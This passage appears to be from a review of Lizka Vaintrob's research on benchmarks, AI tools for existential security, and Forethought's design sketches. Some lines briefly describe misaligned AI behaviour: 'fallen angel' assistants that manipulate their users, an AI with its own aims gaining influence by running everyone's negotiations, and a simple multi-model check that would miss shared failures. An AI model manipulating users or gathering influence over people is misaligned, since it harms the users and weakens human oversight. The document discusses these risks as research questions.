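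She trusts measures with more natural units, such as how much faster people work with AI or how much profit an AI agent earns. Her main example is the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can usually complete. She disclosed that she is friends with Ben West, her former manager at CEA, who worked on the measure. She finds combining many benchmarks less promising, since 20 with the same biases might amount to only about three independent pieces of evidence.

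One reader proposed combining the benchmarks differently, by treating each as a set of contests between models and calculating Elo ratings, as in chess. The scale would then have a clear meaning, because a gap in ratings corresponds to a chance of winning, but the ratings would still depend on which benchmarks were included. Another reader argued that the percentage of correct answers is a reasonable measure, since people already use it to sort each other into jobs. Vaintrob had already quoted a reply to this from the benchmark researcher Greg Burnham, who said that test results go along with practical ability in humans, but that nobody can assume the same of AI. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also argues that benchmarks give little more than a ranking, and adds that tests of humans have the same problem.

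A reader asked why people shouldn't extend a line that has stayed straight so far, even if the scale is distorted, and whether Vaintrob had a counterexample. In her essay, she advises against extending trends on such charts at all. That seems too strict for someone who only wants to predict next year's score, because scores on a distorted scale can still follow a regular pattern. It is better advice for someone who wants to know what next year's models will be able to do. Vaintrob said she had not checked the essay carefully and had no real background in benchmarking or statistics.

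## Research on AI tools and the early effects of AI

In 2019 Vaintrob doubted that AI would pose an existential risk any time soon. By March 2025 she was calling rapid AI progress the greatest driver of such risk, and much of her research at Forethought is about how AI could also help people deal with it. Her main co-author is Owen Cotton-Barratt. The Future of Life Foundation supported his work on their March 2025 paper. Oliver Sourbut, who joined them for later papers, works at the same foundation, according to *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, which he wrote with Goldhaber.

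### Speeding up helpful tools

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, argues for speeding up AI applications that reduce existential risk. Existential security means that this risk is low and stays low. They expect the most useful applications to fall into three groups. Epistemic tools help people anticipate problems, for example by forecasting new technologies or checking facts. Coordination tools help groups make and keep agreements. For instance, an AI arms inspector might be easier to trust with military secrets than a human one. Risk-targeted tools address a particular danger, such as someone synthesising a pandemic virus, or automate AI safety research.

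They don't expect anyone to bring an important tool forward by decades. For the most obviously profitable tools, the gain may be only weeks or months. But when AI is advancing quickly, a few months can change which capability comes first. Suppose that 24 months from now AI will be able to help a novice make a dangerous virus, and that good detection tools would normally take 27 months to arrive. Speeding up detection by four months would bring it a month before the threat instead of three months after.

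They suggest four ways to get such a speed-up. People can collect training data and design tests for a task, or build scaffolding, which is software around a model that helps it do a particular job. They can persuade AI companies and governments to use computing power for the most useful applications. They can remove obstacles that have little to do with AI, such as a confusing interface or a lack of trust.

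Automated negotiation is one example. Rival AI companies might all prefer to slow down together but fail to agree on terms, because time is short and each has secrets it won't reveal. An AI negotiator could consider far more possible deals and receive each side's secrets in confidence. Developers can't easily train a system to negotiate well if they can't score its performance, so someone could build a negotiation benchmark or offer a prize for one. Other bottlenecks would remain. In their coordination sketches of April 2026, Vaintrob and her colleagues wrote that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation did not yet exist, and that parties would sometimes still benefit from misleading the mediator. They suggested practising on smaller disputes, such as the temperature of an office.

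Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt conclude that about 30% of people in the existential risk field should focus on such tools now, and that more than half could reasonably do so once the tools become important. They argue that someone who improves a tool can direct far more intellectual work than they could do alone. They also think many people can contribute at once, whereas in politics they would compete for a few positions of influence. These reasons support moving some people into the area, but don't show that the share should be 30% rather than 10%. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also call the area under-explored relative to its importance, the kind of broad comparison that Vaintrob criticised five months later in "ITN 201".

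Speeding up AI applications could speed up AI in general, leaving less time to prepare. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) respond to this objection by arguing that some tools are peripheral to AI progress. A negotiation tool might attract investment to AI, but it would also draw talented people away from more central work, so they expect the net effect to be very small. They concede that automating one field of research could help to automate others, and say that this downside has to be weighed against the benefit. Their argument is convincing for negotiation tools but weaker for automated safety research, one of their main examples of a tool that could make a decisive difference, because the methods could also help to automate research that makes AI more powerful.

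Another objection is that companies would build the tools anyway. If a charity pays for one, investors may put their money elsewhere, and automation may later make the charity's work almost free to copy. The authors answer that markets can take a year or two to adjust, which may be long enough to matter. They would also choose tools that the market rewards poorly, and work that is slow to automate, such as biological experiments. But the market may reward a tool poorly because few people want to use it, and building it earlier would not change that.

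Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer speeding up good applications of AI to slowing down dangerous ones because a single team can speed up an application without anyone's permission, whereas delaying one requires stopping everyone who might build it. They also expect nearly everyone to welcome beneficial applications. That seems too optimistic, as they later predicted resistance from social media companies that depend on advertising and from public institutions that don't want closer oversight.

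### The order of AI's effects

If a few months can change which capability comes first, it helps to know what order to expect. Cotton-Barratt, Sourbut and Vaintrob take up this question in Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), which Vaintrob shared on the Forum in January 2026. They compare three possible paths:

- On the "silent intelligence explosion" path, AI changes fairly little until a breakthrough lets it improve itself rapidly. Superintelligent AI then arrives in a world much like today's. People should prepare to automate safety research, and perhaps to slow AI development together, while leaving many other problems until superintelligent AI can help.
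- On the "turbocharged economy" path, AI agents first speed up growth and research across many fields. Society learns by trial and error how to handle them, but many people lose their jobs and governments may struggle to keep up. Laws for AI agents and a healthy balance of power become more urgent.
- On the "epistemics first" path, AI becomes part of how people find information and make decisions. This could make large-scale cooperation much easier, or leave many people misled by their own assistants. Plans that rely on today's ways of making collective decisions may stop making sense.

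The paper describes two ways to use this. People could try to change the order, for instance by speeding up work on coordination tools so that they exist before superintelligent AI. Or they could try to make the early changes go well. Early changes are easier to predict, and only people working now can influence them, whereas later problems will get attention from more people and from AI systems.

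One objection is that the silent path is so dangerous that it deserves most of the effort even if it is unlikely. If it has a 20% chance, and a year of work does six times as much good there as on the other paths, preparing for it is still the better choice, since 0.2 × 6 is more than 0.8 × 1. The authors accept that work on the silent path could have unusual influence because so few other people would be paying attention. But they think some other paths also offer extra influence, and their impression is that, in practice, people like them often seem badly placed to help on the silent one. Much depends on that impression, because someone who thinks today's safety research would still be useful after a sudden breakthrough has good reason to continue it.

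They also doubt that the silent path is likely, because technologies rarely advance in large jumps and existing AI already seems close to what some major changes would require. This is a fair reason to expect important changes before superintelligence, though it doesn't show how long people would have to make use of them. They are more confident that the order matters than about what it will be. They tentatively think AI could transform how people understand the world and make decisions before anything like an independent superintelligent agent exists.

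### The design sketches

That view led to a series of design sketches, short descriptions of technologies that near-term AI could make possible. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) introduces them by comparing humanity to space travellers who land on an unknown planet and simply open the airlock, and who would survive only by luck. The series is meant to help readers imagine better tools and encourage people to build them.

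According to Forethought's *Oly Sourbut* page, Cotton-Barratt, Sourbut and Vaintrob wrote the sketches on collective epistemics, or how a society works out what is true. Rose Hadshar joined them for the sketches on personal assistants. The sketches on strategic awareness and coordination appeared on the Forum under Forethought's name, and Vaintrob's profile there, Lizka, includes both.

The most developed example in the collective epistemics set of Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) is "community notes for everything". On the social network X, users can write notes that correct a post or add context. X shows a note to everyone only if readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful. AI systems began writing some of these notes in 2025, though people still decide which ones appear. *Design Sketches* proposes extending the idea to the whole web.

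An AI system would check a page for doubtful claims, draft a short note and link to a longer report with sources. Another model would predict whether a large majority of readers would find the note helpful. If so, the note would appear beside the claim straight away, before the claim spread far. Readers would then rate the note, and their ratings would show whether the prediction was right.

The authors estimate that checking one post would take about 1,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, and cost between one and ten cents. If 10,000 people read the post, that is at most a thousandth of a cent per reader. Another tool in the same set, which marks misleading rhetoric as someone reads, would be much more expensive to run for one person. An hour's reading might cover 600 sentences. At five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens per call, that hour would use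 three million tokens and cost at least $1, possibly hundreds of dollars.

Notes may therefore be cheap enough, but the system would select for agreement rather than truth. It would work best on errors that most readers can recognise once someone points them out. An accurate note might never appear on a question that divides readers along political lines.

Getting people to use the notes may be harder than producing them. *Some tools for collective epistemics* (Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut, 2026) presented the sketches on the Forum, where a user called mako yass replied that hardly any browser extensions become popular. mako yass had found that about 30% of internet users block advertisements, but thought even this was low for something so widely appealing, and added that people had built web annotation tools many times before. Another user, Henry Stanley, was already working on an extension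 and suggested starting with the top 20 posts on the technology site Hacker News, so that contributors would have some chance of being read. A third user proposed putting the tools into AI assistants.

The authors had anticipated much of this. They suggested building notes into existing platforms, or making tools for experts whose work reaches everyone else, as weather satellites help people who never look at satellite data. But the adoption problem also affects their main argument. They expect most of the benefit to come from people lying less because they know others will notice. A tool used by a few careful readers would help those readers but do little to discourage lying.

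Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes personal assistants, or "angels-on-the-shoulder", that help people make decisions they will still endorse later. One would prepare a briefing before an important choice, and another would warn someone who was about to do something they might regret. An "aligned recommender" would ask users, days after they read or watched something, whether it was worth their time, and use their answers to choose later recommendations. In *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, Griffith recalled building such a system about twelve years earlier, which suggests that a basic version doesn't need recent AI. The larger obstacle may be that platforms earn more from advertising when people stay on them longer. *Design Sketches* also warns of "fallen angels", similar assistants that manipulate their users.

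Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) covers strategic awareness, meaning an accurate picture of one's situation and what might happen next. It describes AI tools for forecasting, simulating scenarios, and analysing public information about what powerful people and organisations are doing. Forecasting is the easiest to improve, because developers can score forecasts once the events happen. The authors think these tools are most likely to do good if many people have them, but they expect the main early users to be governments, companies and other organisations. They acknowledge that if better foresight takes more computing power, rich organisations could use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

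### Coordination and the balance of power

The same problem is more serious for coordination tools. In March 2025, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warned that these tools could help small cliques gain and keep power. They also worried that tools for making binding commitments could make threats more credible. The April 2026 sketches respond by looking for "defence-favoured" versions, which help society protect itself more than they help people attack it.

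In one sketch, an AI facilitator interviews between three and 300 people separately, works out where they agree, and revises a proposal until most can accept it. In another, AI compares an institution's internal records with its public statements without showing the records to anyone. The paper cites the British Post Office, whose faulty Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions, as a case where better oversight could have prevented great harm. A third tool would inspect one side's confidential data to check whether that side was keeping an agreement, report the result to both sides, and delete the data.

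Confidential tools could also help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup. The authors answer that people will almost certainly build coordination technology anyway, and that working on it early gives more influence over which versions appear and who can use them. Better coordination might also let AI developers agree to be cautious and help the public resist a group trying to seize power. The authors still call it an open question whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

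Their point about inevitability is a better argument for shaping these tools than for speeding them up. If the tools are coming anyway, speeding them up could also give plotters an earlier opportunity. It makes most sense to speed up tools that work in the open, such as the facilitator, because secret groups gain less from them. The case is much less clear for confidential monitoring, which the authors also consider one of the hardest tools to build.

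One Forum reader worried that an honest AI negotiator would put its owner at a disadvantage against a person who exaggerated or later broke the deal. A co-author replied that an AI negotiator could still withhold information, and that it could earn a reputation for honesty more easily than an individual could. Such a reputation would help most when people deal with each other repeatedly, and less in a single high-stakes negotiation.

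Another reader feared that an AI system with its own aims could gain influence by managing everyone's negotiations and disputes. The author was more worried, for now, about people manipulating the systems, because many of the tools could run on models not much stronger than existing ones. The author suggested running several older models in parallel and investigating any disagreements, which would catch some failures but miss any that all the models shared.

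A third reader asked whether the team had built prototypes. The author said they had not, although two of them had helped run a fellowship where some participants did. They doubted that simple prototypes would show much beyond whether current language models were already good enough, and weren't sure they were the best people to build them. The sketches' claims about what is feasible therefore rest mainly on the authors' judgement and on existing related tools.

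### Other papers and current focus

Vaintrob's "The AI Adoption Gap" (April 2025) is about preparing the US government for advanced AI. It appeared less than three weeks after she and Cotton-Barratt encouraged people to help institutions with important functions, including democratic oversight, to automate their work.

In July 2025 she posted what she called a shallow review of transformative AI's implications for animal welfare, a cause she had been reluctant to prioritise in 2019. By April 2026 the post had 163 karma, more than any other she had published since announcing her departure from CEA.

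"Which questions can't we punt?" (February 2026) is about which questions people can't leave for later. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt had written in 2025 that some current work could wait until AI could do it cheaply.

In a rough note from 2026, Vaintrob describes a tension between reach and precision. Someone can aim for a small, nearby effect and be fairly sure of getting it, or aim for a large, distant one and have much less control over the result. She looks for things close enough to predict that will also influence much of what follows, and thinks the early effects of AI are one example.

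She still thinks people focus too much on something like the silent path, and too little on how AI could massively change the world before any system is powerful enough to take control from humanity, and whether people can make those changes go better. She has not shown how researchers divide their time, so this claim rests on her impression of the field.

Vaintrob also worries that AI could damage society's ability to make sense of events. She thinks the design of the new tools will matter, and so will who adopts them and how soon. She has been discussing this with Cotton-Barratt, Sourbut and Hadshar, but they haven't had time to discuss it as much as she would like.
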